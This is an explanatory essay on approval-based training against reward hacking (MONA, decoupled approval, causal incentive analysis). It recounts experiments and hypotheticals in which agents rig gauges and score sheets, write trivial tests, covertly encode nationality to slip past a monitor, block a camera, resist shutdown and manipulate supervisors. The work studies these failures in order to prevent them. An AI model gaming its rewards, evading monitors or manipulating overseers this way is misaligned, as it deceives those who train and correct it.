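In the third row, the agent that values the pump accepts retirement because the pump will run well without it. The zero-discount agent accepts retirement because it would lose only later scores. But it would have a reason to stop the owner from switching it off before giving today's score. It would also have a reason to survive, one step at a time, if the owner gave high scores for staying in service.

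*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general test. In the test's simplest form, an agent intended an outcome if it would have found a different action just as good as the one it took, had that other action been certain to produce the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would want to start the fire just as much if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he foresees its destruction but does not intend it.

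If the pump is guaranteed to be sound tomorrow even when the agent only patches it, the agent that values the pump's rewards switches to patching, which is now worth 5 + 9 = 14 against 11 for repairing. The switch shows that it had intended to make the pump sound. The zero-discount agent still repairs, because the owner's scores haven't changed. For this agent, the sound pump has the same status as Alice's car has for Bob. If patching is instead guaranteed to earn a score of 11, it becomes as good as repairing, which shows that the zero-discount agent was aiming at the score.

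The test meets the sceptic's demand for evidence, because it depends on how an agent's choices change when its circumstances change. Ward and colleagues define intention in two ways, one based on an agent's beliefs and utility and the other on its behaviour alone. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent still chooses optimally when its environment changes and adapts its behaviour only to gain utility. Their refined version also allows for an agent that acts for several reasons at once, none of which would be enough alone.

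The sceptic is right that behaviour cannot rule out every far-sighted description of the zero-discount agent. Any table of approval scores is the action value of some reward, so some far-sighted agent would match the zero-discount agent in every row. In the guaranteed-score case, for example, this agent would receive a penalty of 36 for altering the sheet, which exactly cancels the 0.9 × 40 it could expect tomorrow. Under both descriptions, however, the agent will not give up any approval now for a sound pump, a higher score or a longer life later. That is the property that matters for safety, and neither ordinary far-sighted agent in the table has it in full.

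### What the agent has an incentive to control

The pump cases cover only a few later events. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to check every variable in a situation by drawing a causal influence diagram. The diagram has nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. One node represents the agent's decision, one or more represent its utility, and the rest represent other features of the situation. An arrow means that the node at its tail directly influences the node at its head. Arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe before it acts.

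An agent has a control incentive over a variable only if it could gain by setting that variable and its decision can actually affect it. Tomorrow's weather might matter a great deal to an agent, but it has no control incentive over weather that it cannot change. Everitt and colleagues define a control incentive over a variable X by the condition that, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

given what the agent has observed. On the right is the utility the agent expects when it acts optimally. On the left is the utility it would expect if X alone responded as though the agent had chosen some action d, while everything else stayed the same.

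Let X be the condition of the pump tomorrow and let d be patching. The far-sighted agent repairs the pump and expects a utility of 11. If tomorrow's pump were in the condition patching would leave it in, with everything else unchanged, the agent would get 2, so it has a control incentive over tomorrow's pump. The zero-discount agent would still get its 11 points of approval, so it has no such incentive. If X is today's approval instead, changing it to what patching would earn lowers the zero-discount agent's utility from 11 to 5, so that agent has a control incentive over today's approval.

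We can often find these incentives without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive over X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the agent's utility. They apply this to a program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the program may have an incentive to change those opinions. For instance, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict.

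The proposed remedy is to reward the program for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. The program still has an incentive to recommend posts with many predicted clicks, so it still offers what the user wants. This works only if the model predicts how the original user would respond, without the effects of earlier posts.

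MONA, a training method from Farquhar and colleagues, removes incentives in a similar way by replacing later rewards with an overseer's forecast. Their Theorem 3.1 compares an agent trained with MONA to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. Let aᵢ be the action at step i, sᵢ the state it produces within that step, and T the final step.

- The MONA agent has a control incentive over sᵢ, the immediate reward at step i and the approval at step i. It has none over the later states sᵢ₊₁, …, s_T or the later rewards rᵢ₊₁, …, r_T.
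- The ordinary agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i to step T.

The proof consists of following the arrows. For the ordinary agent, every later reward is part of its utility, and a path leads to each one:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

Every state and reward on such a path satisfies the condition. For the MONA agent, only the immediate reward and the approval at step i count as utility, and paths lead from aᵢ through sᵢ to both. The action still influences later states and rewards, but no arrows lead from those to the agent's present utility.

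The theorem shows that no choice of numbers can create a control incentive unless the diagram contains a path. A path only makes an incentive possible, and the diagram does not show how strong the incentive is or whether it is present in a particular case. For example, if an owner gave every action the same score, the agent would have no incentive to influence the approval.

An agent can also affect the future without having an incentive to do so. The zero-discount agent's repair changes tomorrow's pump just as much as anyone else's would. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent could carry out a multi-step reward hack by accident, if the preparatory step happened to earn a high reward of its own. They consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for such hacks, because harmful strategies that still look good are hard to find by chance.

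Under the theorem, the agent can still target present approval, and whether later steps are protected depends on when the owner scores the action. If the owner waits until tomorrow and scores the repair by the pressure gauge reading, the diagram gains an arrow from tomorrow's state to the approval for today's action. The agent then has an incentive to control tomorrow's reading, even though its discount factor is still zero.

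## Reward from an overseer who looks ahead

The pump's owner can score a repair by reasoning about its consequences, or can wait to see them first. Waiting gives the agent a reason to tamper with what the owner will see, so much of the argument over using approval as a reward is about how well an overseer can judge actions by reasoning alone.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. In his proposal, an AI system called Arthur estimates how highly its human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Unlike a goal-directed chess program, which makes the moves it expects to lead to a win, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh would think best.

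Arthur acts only on what looks good to both it and Hugh, so the weaker judge limits the quality of its decisions. Hugh still benefits, because Arthur is much cheaper and faster than he is. Christiano also expected mistakes to do less damage than they would in a system given a goal. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, he gets a half-hearted assistant and will probably notice, whereas a powerful system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from him.

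Hugh's ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead give −1,000 for driving onto a collapsing bridge, the expected rating for driving falls to about −9, and Arthur takes the detour.

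Christiano was mainly concerned with how an agent decides. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into training algorithms that treat approval as the reward and set γ to 0. MONA, also from DeepMind, followed in January 2025. In the online discussion of a post by Farquhar and colleagues, the senior author, Rohin Shah, traced the idea to Christiano and said that the MONA paper was meant to state it more rigorously, show where the safety benefits come from and test them.

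### How MONA works

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy π that chooses, in each state sᵢ, the action a with the highest total of present and expected later reward:

π(sᵢ) = argmaxₐ ( r(sᵢ, a) + E[v(sᵢ₊₁)] )

Here "argmaxₐ" means the action that makes the expression largest, and v is the discounted value of the next state. One-step optimisation keeps only r(sᵢ, a). MONA does the same but splits that reward into two parts:

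π(sᵢ) = argmaxₐ ( rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a) )

The first part, rᴵ, is the instantaneous reward for what the action achieves in its own step. The second, rᴬ, is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. For the pump, a repair earns an instantaneous reward of 2 and an approval of 9, while a patch earns an instantaneous reward of 5 and no approval. Farquhar and colleagues note that in practice an overseer may give one score that covers both parts.

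The ordinary objective and MONA's both contain a term for the future, but the ordinary term comes from later rewards and MONA's comes from the overseer's approval. In ordinary training, later rewards reinforce the earlier actions that led to them, whether or not anyone understands the connection. Suppose the agent happens to rig the pressure gauge during training, and its next few patches then register as perfect repairs. Ordinary training reinforces the rigging because it led to those readings. MONA reinforces it only according to the reward for that step, which is 0 plus whatever approval the owner gives for spending an hour behind the gauge.

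The owner only has to see less point in the sabotage than in a repair, even without recognising it as sabotage. Lindner explained to Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, that the preparations for a long hack tend to look strange to people even when they can't tell what they are for.

Scoring each step of a model's work separately, which some developers already do and call process supervision, does not achieve this by itself. If training adds up the scores in the usual way, the agent learns to take steps that look good and also lead to high rewards later, including rewards it gets by hacking.

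Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware. A scanner that checks outgoing code would probably catch the ransomware. But if developers use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code brings no extra reward, because it doesn't make the step look more useful to the overseer.

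### How long a step should be

MONA does not protect against a hack that fits inside one step, so the length of a step matters. Many tasks have a natural unit, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use the largest unit that they can evaluate accurately, and to keep it safely shorter than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. A step may be quite long for a weak agent, but they say it may have to be very short for a strongly superhuman one, and nobody knows how short.

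Developers can also let the agent look a few steps ahead. In the M-step variant, the agent maximises

E[ rᴵ(i) + γ·rᴵ(i+1) + … + γᴹ·rᴵ(i+M) + rᴬ(i+M+1) ]

where rᴵ(j) and rᴬ(j) are the instantaneous reward and the approval at step j. The agent does its own planning for the present step and the next M, and the approval at the following step stands in for everything later. With M = 0, the agent counts one instantaneous reward, although the approval then belongs to its next action and not, as in basic MONA, to its present one. Unlike discounting, which reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, the M-step variant can give nearby rewards a high weight and still cut off all rewards beyond a fixed point.

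To see what a longer horizon does, suppose a repaired pump earns 10 at the next step and then needs a patch, which earns 5. Rigging the gauge takes one step and earns 0, after which every patch registers as 10. The table gives each plan's total reward with γ = 0.9, excluding approval.

| Instantaneous rewards counted | Keep patching | Repair first | Rig the gauge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
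| 2 | 9.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 13.55 | 15.05 | 17.1 |

An agent that counts one reward will repair the pump only if the owner approves. One that counts two will repair it without approval, and one that counts three will rig the gauge. A slightly longer horizon can therefore make up for poor approval, but developers would have to know how many steps the shortest worthwhile hack takes.

The effects of the M-step variant are also harder to predict. When the horizon covers more than one step, the agent's present choice depends on what it will do later, and rewards beyond the present horizon help shape those later choices. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence to be milder than that of ordinary training, but do not prove it.

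### Six ways to produce the approval

The formula for MONA does not specify how the overseer arrives at rᴬ. Farquhar and colleagues describe six possibilities, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves of an action if it would help them do so.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on with the task, but does not observe what the agent does next.
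3. The overseer hands the prediction to a more powerful forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen.
4. The overseer actually finishes the task, in an accurate simulator or in the real environment, and bases the approval on the reward they achieve.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases the approval on the result.
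6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment. The overseer observes the final reward and does the same calculation that ordinary reinforcement learning would have done.

The first method is the most restrictive, because the overseer must be able to complete the plan. Under this method, a pump owner who could not operate a new valve would see no value in the agent fitting one. The second method relies on people often being able to judge a plan they could not have devised or carried out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments.

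The sixth method makes MONA equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same incentives. The fifth is nearly equivalent if the simulator is perfect. If the simulator is imperfect, the agent at least has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks. For example, if the simulated pump has no gauge that the agent can reach, rigging the real gauge will not earn it more approval.

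### How outcomes bring the incentive back

The fourth method can still be unsafe. The overseer takes over after a single step, so the agent has no later steps in which to carry out a plan, but it can use that one step to influence what the overseer does next. In one test environment designed by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from the summary alone. The data are biased so that using nationality would improve the results. When a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the summary, the model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen copy responded to the tone without any plan to cheat.

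The agent's action affects a later result, real or simulated, that determines the overseer's approval of that action, as when an owner waits for tomorrow's gauge reading before approving. The proof that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states assumes that actions don't affect approval through later results.

A sufficiently accurate forecast can create the same problem. In the loan example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. An overseer who saw only the market price would approve of the summary without knowing why the predicted reward was high. When Farquhar and colleagues first presented the method, they listed a prediction market among the acceptable sources of approval, although their paper warned of this danger. Three months later, they said more firmly that an overseer must not use a highly accurate simulator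 or a prediction market to find out what will happen and then rate the outcome. The overseer should approve only of routes to a good result that a trusted human can imagine and endorse.

Filan pointed out that the danger is greatest when the overseer has a middling amount of insight, enough to foresee that a plan will pay off but not that the payoff will come from a hack. Such an overseer will approve of the preparations. For instance, an AI system might propose an unusual corporate structure, and the overseer might correctly predict large profits without realising that they will come from something shady. An overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff has no reason to approve of the preparations, and one who foresees both the payoff and the hack will reject them.

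Lindner thought the two safe cases were more likely than the middle one, because he found it hard to imagine an overseer who predicts results well but overlooks how they come about. Filan then suggested a case in which this could easily happen. The agent sets up a second optimiser, such as another program or a company, and gives it a target. The overseer checks that the target is sensible and reasonably expects the optimiser to hit it, but cannot foresee how. Lindner agreed that approving such a step amounts to approving in advance anything that scores well on the target. He called this the key problem in choosing an approval signal and said his team had no general answer.

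### The dispute over cost

In 2020 Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the paper on decoupled approval, argued against relying on myopic training, which reinforces each action only with the reward from its own step. He thought it demanded too much of the overseer and added little safety.

When an agent sends an email in ordinary training, the overseer can give it a reward of 0, wait for the answer and then reward or punish the agent based on the outcome. The training algorithm works out how much credit the email deserves. In myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it. The overseer must therefore predict what the agent could otherwise have learned from results, and Ngo concluded that the overseer would need to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin. AlphaGo's developers only had to reward it for winning. Ngo estimated that the project would have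 taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merits of each move in advance.

Shah replied that somebody has to predict long-term effects, because nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback on one action. If the agent acts on its own predictions, people have to trust it to choose what they would consider good, and they do not yet know how to ensure that it will. Shah preferred to have the overseer make the predictions, with help from AI. Ngo accepted that plans lasting years or decades require prediction under either kind of training. But in many tasks the relevant results appear within minutes, and he saw no reason to ignore them.

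Shah was also less troubled by the need for a stronger overseer. In a proposal called iterated amplification, a person would break a hard question into parts and give them to copies of the AI system. In another, called debate, two AI systems would argue in front of a human judge. In both schemes, the person and machines together could be wiser than the agent in training. They would also be slow and expensive, so people would still want the agent. Such an agent could be better than any human but still weaker than its overseer.

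The two also disagreed about manipulation. Ngo imagined an AI system that writes bestselling novels. To prevent it from manipulating anyone, its developers let it write only one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor approves or disapproves of each. The system plans a novel that contains pro-AI propaganda and submits the first paragraph. To judge the paragraph, the supervisor has to predict how the book will continue. If the prediction is detailed enough, the supervisor in effect reads the propaganda, is swayed by it and gives the paragraph a slightly higher score. Training then reinforces the planning that produced the paragraph.

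The supervisor might instead predict only that the book will turn into propaganda, not what it will say. Ngo answered that the supervisor could not then tell whether the propaganda would help the book sell. He argued that a forecast too vague to reproduce the manipulation would also be too vague to train a capable agent. For example, the supervisor has to foresee months in advance that a rocket will need a particular bolt in order to approve of making it.

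Shah's main argument for approval was that a small error in most simple reward functions can reward a catastrophe. These functions encourage an agent to gather resources and resist interference, because doing so helps with almost any goal. An approval score rewards this behavior only if the overseer thinks it is right in the case at hand. Shah mentioned a well-known program that learned to drive a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

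Ngo doubted that this difference would survive in a useful system. If a supervisor approves of actions because they will lead to more berries, the agent will learn to gain whatever power the supervisor expects to help. Shah said that the supervisor would disapprove on seeing the agent try to take over the world for berries. Ngo replied that a supervisor who hands out rewards could penalise the same attempt. Another participant suggested that a dangerous plan would require many separate judgements to go wrong together. Ngo did not think that the judgements were really separate, since the supervisor asks the same question about every action.

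Both agreed that their main disagreement was over whether people can give useful approval without estimating consequences. Shah thought they could, because people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb. For example, most people reject killing one patient to save five others with the organs, and he doubted that they do so by comparing outcomes. He conceded that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than itself would probably have to focus on consequences.

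The novelist can sway the supervisor only if the supervisor predicts what the novelist will write next. In the first method of producing approval, the supervisor asks "Could I finish a good novel from here?" and never imagines the propaganda, so the propaganda cannot raise the score. But this supervisor will not approve of an opening that only a better writer could use. In the second method, the supervisor predicts how the agent itself will continue, which removes this limit but exposes the supervisor to whatever the agent has planned. Ngo's argument is therefore strong against the second method but weak against the first, where his complaint about cost applies most strongly.

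Lindner gave a different answer when Filan asked him about the novelist. He agreed that a manipulative policy could earn the highest approval, but thought training was unlikely to find it. Ngo's example begins with a system that already plans to manipulate its supervisor, whereas training starts from a system without such a plan and changes it in small steps, each of which has to earn more approval than the alternatives.

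Filan was less sure, and imagined an AI system that makes chemicals and happens to find one that is mildly intoxicating. The overseer foresees feeling pleasantly woozy and approving of the result, and so approves of the chemical now. Each slightly stronger version then earns slightly more reward. Filan admitted that the story was unrealistic and required a foolish overseer, and Lindner did not object to its logic. Small steps can therefore lead to manipulation, but only when the overseer treats their own future approval as evidence that things have gone well.

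### Waiting for the results

Ngo considered a compromise that he called "semi-myopia". The overseer watches a whole series of actions and their results before giving each action an approval score. For example, the overseer judges an email after reading the reply. Training still reinforces each action by its own score alone, so the agent's discount factor can remain zero.

This greatly reduces how much the overseer has to predict, but it gives up the protection against long hacks. Suppose ten actions together deceive the overseer into thinking the final state is wonderful. Looking back, the overseer gives all ten a high score, and training reinforces them. Ordinary training would do the same after a single large reward at the end. As Ngo put it, the overseer now assigns the credit that the algorithm would otherwise have assigned. In this respect, semi-myopia is close to the sixth way of producing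 approval, although an overseer who examines each action separately may still notice a problem that would not show up in a final reward.

An overseer can also look only slightly ahead. In the discussion with readers of Farquhar and colleagues' post, Shah recommended showing the overseer the state immediately after each action when the agent operates a computer. An inattentive overseer might approve of clicking on "Menu" when the task is to book a table. Seeing the page that opens would prevent many such errors, and Shah thought showing it was mostly safe. The further ahead the overseer looks, the more steps a hack can have and still raise the approval for its first step.

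### What the approval cannot catch or teach

MONA does not prevent hacks within a single step, so a chatbot trained with it could still flatter its user in one reply. In a programming environment designed by Farquhar and colleagues, the agent sometimes wrote code that checked for each expected test input and returned the matching answer instead of solving the problem. They added a penalty for long programs to discourage this.

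They consider such hacks easier to deal with than long ones. In a single step, the agent has fewer ways to deceive the overseer and can do less damage, and it starts from a situation that people still understand. Over many steps, it can move into unfamiliar situations where the overseer has little to go on except the reward. This practical argument depends on keeping steps small. If one step is an entire computer program, it may contain much that the overseer cannot check.

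The other limitation is that the agent will not learn a good strategy if the overseer cannot see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37, which baffled top players in 2016, would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They therefore expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary training, and in early 2025 they did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

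MONA can still produce an agent that is better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for an overseer whose approval is the expected value of the next state, on the assumption that the overseer takes over from there. The agent then chooses

π(s) = argmaxₐ ( rᴵ(s, a) + E[v_overseer(s′)] )

The expression in brackets is the action value of a under the overseer's policy. In every state, the agent picks an action at least as good as the one the overseer would have picked. A standard theorem of reinforcement learning guarantees that such a policy collects at least as much total reward as the overseer's. For example, the pump's owner might always patch out of habit, but know that a sound pump is worth 10 at the next step. The owner's approval then favours the repair, and the agent does better than the owner would. The guarantee covers only the measured reward, and it holds only if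 the overseer estimates the action values correctly.

This result also indicates that an agent would miss a surprising Go move whose strength depends on later moves that the overseer would neither play nor expect, because that move would earn no approval. A surprising move does earn approval if the overseer can see that the new position is good once the move is on the board.

Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that move 37 belongs in the second group. When Lee Sedol returned to the table and saw AlphaGo's move, he thought about it for a long time rather than dismissing it as a blunder, and the commentators seemed to grasp some of its purpose. Filan guessed that a leading professional assessing the position might have favoured the move, but a strong amateur would not have. He thought some of the new openings discovered by Go programs were better examples, because experts could not see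 their point until they had played the position forward by about ten moves, in a game that usually lasts about 200.

Lindner replied that a team of experts debating each move might approve of many moves that none of them would have found, which could take an agent well beyond human level. He compared this to supervising students, where he can recognise an excellent research proposal that he would not have thought of himself. Filan proposed testing the idea by training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur and measuring how far it surpasses that amateur.

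### Scoring an action the agent did not take

Even an overseer who never looks at later results has to communicate a score, and the agent may be able to interfere with that score in the present step. Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval to remove the incentive for one kind of interference. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to score the other, called the query. Training adjusts the agent using only the query's score.

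Suppose the agent can quickly rig the owner's score sheet to add 20 points to whatever score the owner enters in this step. The owner would score rigging at 0. If the agent receives scores for the actions it takes, rigging earns 20 and beats repairing. With decoupled approval, the extra 20 points go to whichever action the agent happened to ask about. If the agent rigs the sheet one time in ten, every query gains 2 points on average.

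| Action | Owner's true score | Score recorded when the agent takes the action | Average score recorded for a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the pump | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| Patch the pump | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Rig the score sheet | 0 | 20 | 2 |

The order in the last column is the same as the owner's, so training favours the repair. Uesato and colleagues prove this for a common family of training methods. Let k be the query, δ(s, k) its true score and c the number of points that tampering adds. The average adjustment to the agent is proportional to

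E[ δ(s, k) · ∇log π(k|s) ] + E[c] · E[ ∇log π(k|s) ]

where ∇log π(k|s) is the change in the agent's settings that would make k more likely. The second term can be split in this way because the agent draws the two actions independently. It equals zero, because the probabilities of all actions must sum to 1 and no adjustment can make every action more likely at once. Only the true scores remain.

One test of the method used a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples and its score is stored as the distance between two blocks, which it can push. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to tampering in 78% of episodes. With approval and a discount factor of zero, the better of two algorithms tampered in 18%, mainly when the blocks lay on the agent's way to the apples. Decoupling reduced this to 6%, the same rate as for an agent whose reward was secure. A penalty for detected tampering failed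 because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. The approval in these tests came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the results provide little evidence of how well a human overseer would do.

The proof assumes that tampering changes the scores of all queries equally, so it does not cover what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score only for queries about themselves. Suppose that rigging the sheet adds 20 points only when the query is also about rigging it. If the agent rigs the sheet one time in ten, such a query earns 2 points on average, and training still discourages rigging. If the agent already rigs it more than 55% of the time, the query averages more than 11 points and earns more than the repair. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method remains safe if such actions are rare at the start, but they leave the proof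 to future work. Decoupling also does not protect against a query whose wording misleads the overseer.

Decoupling gives the overseer less information. The owner can at least look at the pump when scoring a repair that the agent has carried out, but has to imagine the result of a repair that the agent only asked about, because the real pump shows the effects of some other action. Shah's suggestion of letting the overseer see the next state would not help here, because the state that would follow the proposed repair never comes about.

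## Experiments with one-step optimisation and far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA at a machine learning conference in July 2025. They tested it in three small environments, each built so that an agent could benefit from a reward hack that takes more than one step. Two use a language model and have two steps per episode. The third is a simple grid on which the agent can make up to 50 moves.

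In the two language-model environments, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards. Ordinary training lets the reward for the second step reinforce the action in the first. MONA splits each recorded episode into one-step episodes and trains on them in the usual way, so any difference in the results comes from splitting the episodes.

### An agent that writes its own tests

In the coding environment, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller language models of 2024. It read a programming problem and wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but was not instructed to check how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code.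 Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. They also had ten to twenty trusted tests for each problem, which did not affect the agent's reward.

The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 and the agent's program passes 70% of them, while trivial tests score 0.8 and the program passes them all. In ordinary training, the total reward is 0.09 + 0.7 = 0.79 with thorough tests and 0.08 + 1 = 1.08 with trivial ones, so trivial tests get the higher reward. In MONA, the reward for the test-writing step leaves out the program's score, so thorough tests get the higher reward, 0.09 compared with 0.08.

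The results followed this pattern in ten runs of each method with different random seeds. After 300 to 400 rounds of training, both agents wrote better programs, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word in a text, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent included whole sentences. By about 500 rounds, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list.

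The ordinary agent earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did clearly worse on the trusted tests. It is almost true by definition that the ordinary agent would earn more, since only ordinary training maximises the total reward over both steps, so the trusted tests are the real evidence of which agent is better.

Some features of the set-up encouraged cheating. Gemini already solved such problems well, so Farquhar and colleagues left room for training to improve it by telling it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. They believe this subtly changed what the model tried during training. In early versions of the environment, the model had so little tendency to cheat that both methods produced honest agents. The penalty for long code probably made the cheating worse, because returning a list unchanged takes less code than sorting it.

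Filan asked why the MONA agent did not also write ten copies of a correct test, since the copies would still be correct. Lindner gave two reasons. First, the model did not tend to write such tests at the start, and one-step training did not push it towards them. Second, the grader seems to have given fuller tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. Lindner thought the second reason mattered more, but the team never ran the experiment with a grader that rewarded correctness alone.

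Lindner thinks this makes the experiment more realistic, because a human grader would also find ten identical tests odd. But it also shows that MONA needs the overseer to score the honest first step at least slightly higher. If the scores were equal, one-step training would favour neither kind of test, just as the zero-discount agent has no preference between a patch and a repair that bring the same reward today. The model's existing habits would then determine which kind of test it wrote.

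### Loan decisions

The agent in the loan environment was also Gemini 1.5 Flash. It had to summarise an application without revealing nationality, then make a decision from that summary. A monitor, again a fixed copy of the model, penalised any mention or hint of nationality in the summary. The agent received +1 if its decision matched the answer recorded in the data and −1 otherwise.

Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that the applicant's cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) predicted the recorded answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. The best average reward for an agent that ignores nationality is therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and a higher average is a sign that nationality has influenced the decisions.

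Across five seeds, the MONA agent reached a reward of roughly 0.4 and the ordinary agent scored higher. The monitor gave both agents average penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality on each application, keeping the recorded answer the same. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. So the ordinary agent's decisions had come to depend on nationality despite the monitor.

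This is good evidence that ordinary training can defeat a monitor, but weaker evidence about far-sighted approval, because the approval played very little part in the results. In one experiment the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the results were much the same. Nothing else rewarded a useful summary, and Filan wondered why the MONA agent wrote good ones. Lindner said that each application contained only five to ten relevant facts and the summary had no length limit, so the agent could repeat them all. He expected the agent to perform somewhat worse with long applications and short summaries, because it would have to choose which facts to keep. A developer could then add approval for summaries that contain all the relevant facts.

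Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether the ordinary agent's hack needed both steps. They gave its summaries to an unchanging copy of the original model and compared the copy's reward with the agent's own. Early in training the two rewards differed little, so the hack lay almost entirely in the summary. Later the agent earned much more reward than the copy, which indicates that it had learned to coordinate how it wrote and read its summaries. By their definition, only this later strategy is a multi-step reward hack.

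### Approval from a frozen copy

The frozen-copy test mentioned earlier was run in the same environment. It used the reward for the copy's loan decision as the approval for the agent's summary, but still trained the agent one step at a time.

A frozen copy doesn't learn, so the agent and its later self cannot develop a joint strategy. But when Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationalities on the applications, the decisions again changed with nationality. They had not when the approval came from a language model that only rated the summary.

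Because the copy's decision set the approval, the agent needed only a consistent way of influencing the copy, not its cooperation. The same would happen if the pump's owner had an apprentice take over after each job and scored the job by the apprentice's final gauge reading. If leaving a spanner beside the gauge made the apprentice more likely to knock the reading upwards, the agent would learn to leave it there.

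Early in ordinary training, too, the agent's hack relied on how the original model already read summaries. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping outcomes out of the approval, which rules out several existing methods for automatically scoring a model's steps.

### Blocking the camera

The team studied longer tasks in a gridworld called Camera Dropbox because, Lindner told Filan, multi-step reinforcement learning was difficult to get working on language models. The gridworld is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can instead use a box to block the camera's view and then push both boxes in.

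Suppose the honest route takes 8 moves and the hack takes 20. The honest route earns 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 and the hack earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. An agent that counts all 50 possible moves will prefer the hack, but one that counts only the next 10 cannot count the second box.

Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration to calculate the agent's choices exactly, and varied how many steps of reward it counted. To produce the approval, they computed an honest policy, which pushes in only one box, and scored each action by how well that policy would do afterwards. Blocking the camera earns no special approval, because it doesn't bring the honest policy closer to its goal. They also added random noise to the scores to imitate a less reliable overseer, and in a further test they removed the approval.

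| Approval | Counts one step | Counts a moderate number of steps | Counts all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact** | Pushes in one box | Pushes in one box | Blocks the camera |
| **Very noisy** | Often fails | Pushes in one box | Blocks the camera |
| **None** | Usually fails | Pushes in one box | Blocks the camera |

The boundaries between these outcomes are gradual. As the horizon grows, the agent first cheats from starting positions where the hack takes few moves, and eventually from all of them. With noisy approval, Lindner put the safe range at roughly 5 to 15 steps. More noise raises the lower end, because the agent has to do more of its own planning to make up for the overseer's mistakes. It has little effect on the upper end, which depends mainly on how many moves the hack takes.

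Foresight in the reward let the agent perform competently with a short horizon, which kept it from cheating. However, when the noise in the approval had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box, the agent cheated more than it did without approval.

In another version of the grid, the agent needed one, two or three partly transparent boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it cheated. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that developers of a real system would not know the length of the shortest hack and would have to estimate it cautiously.

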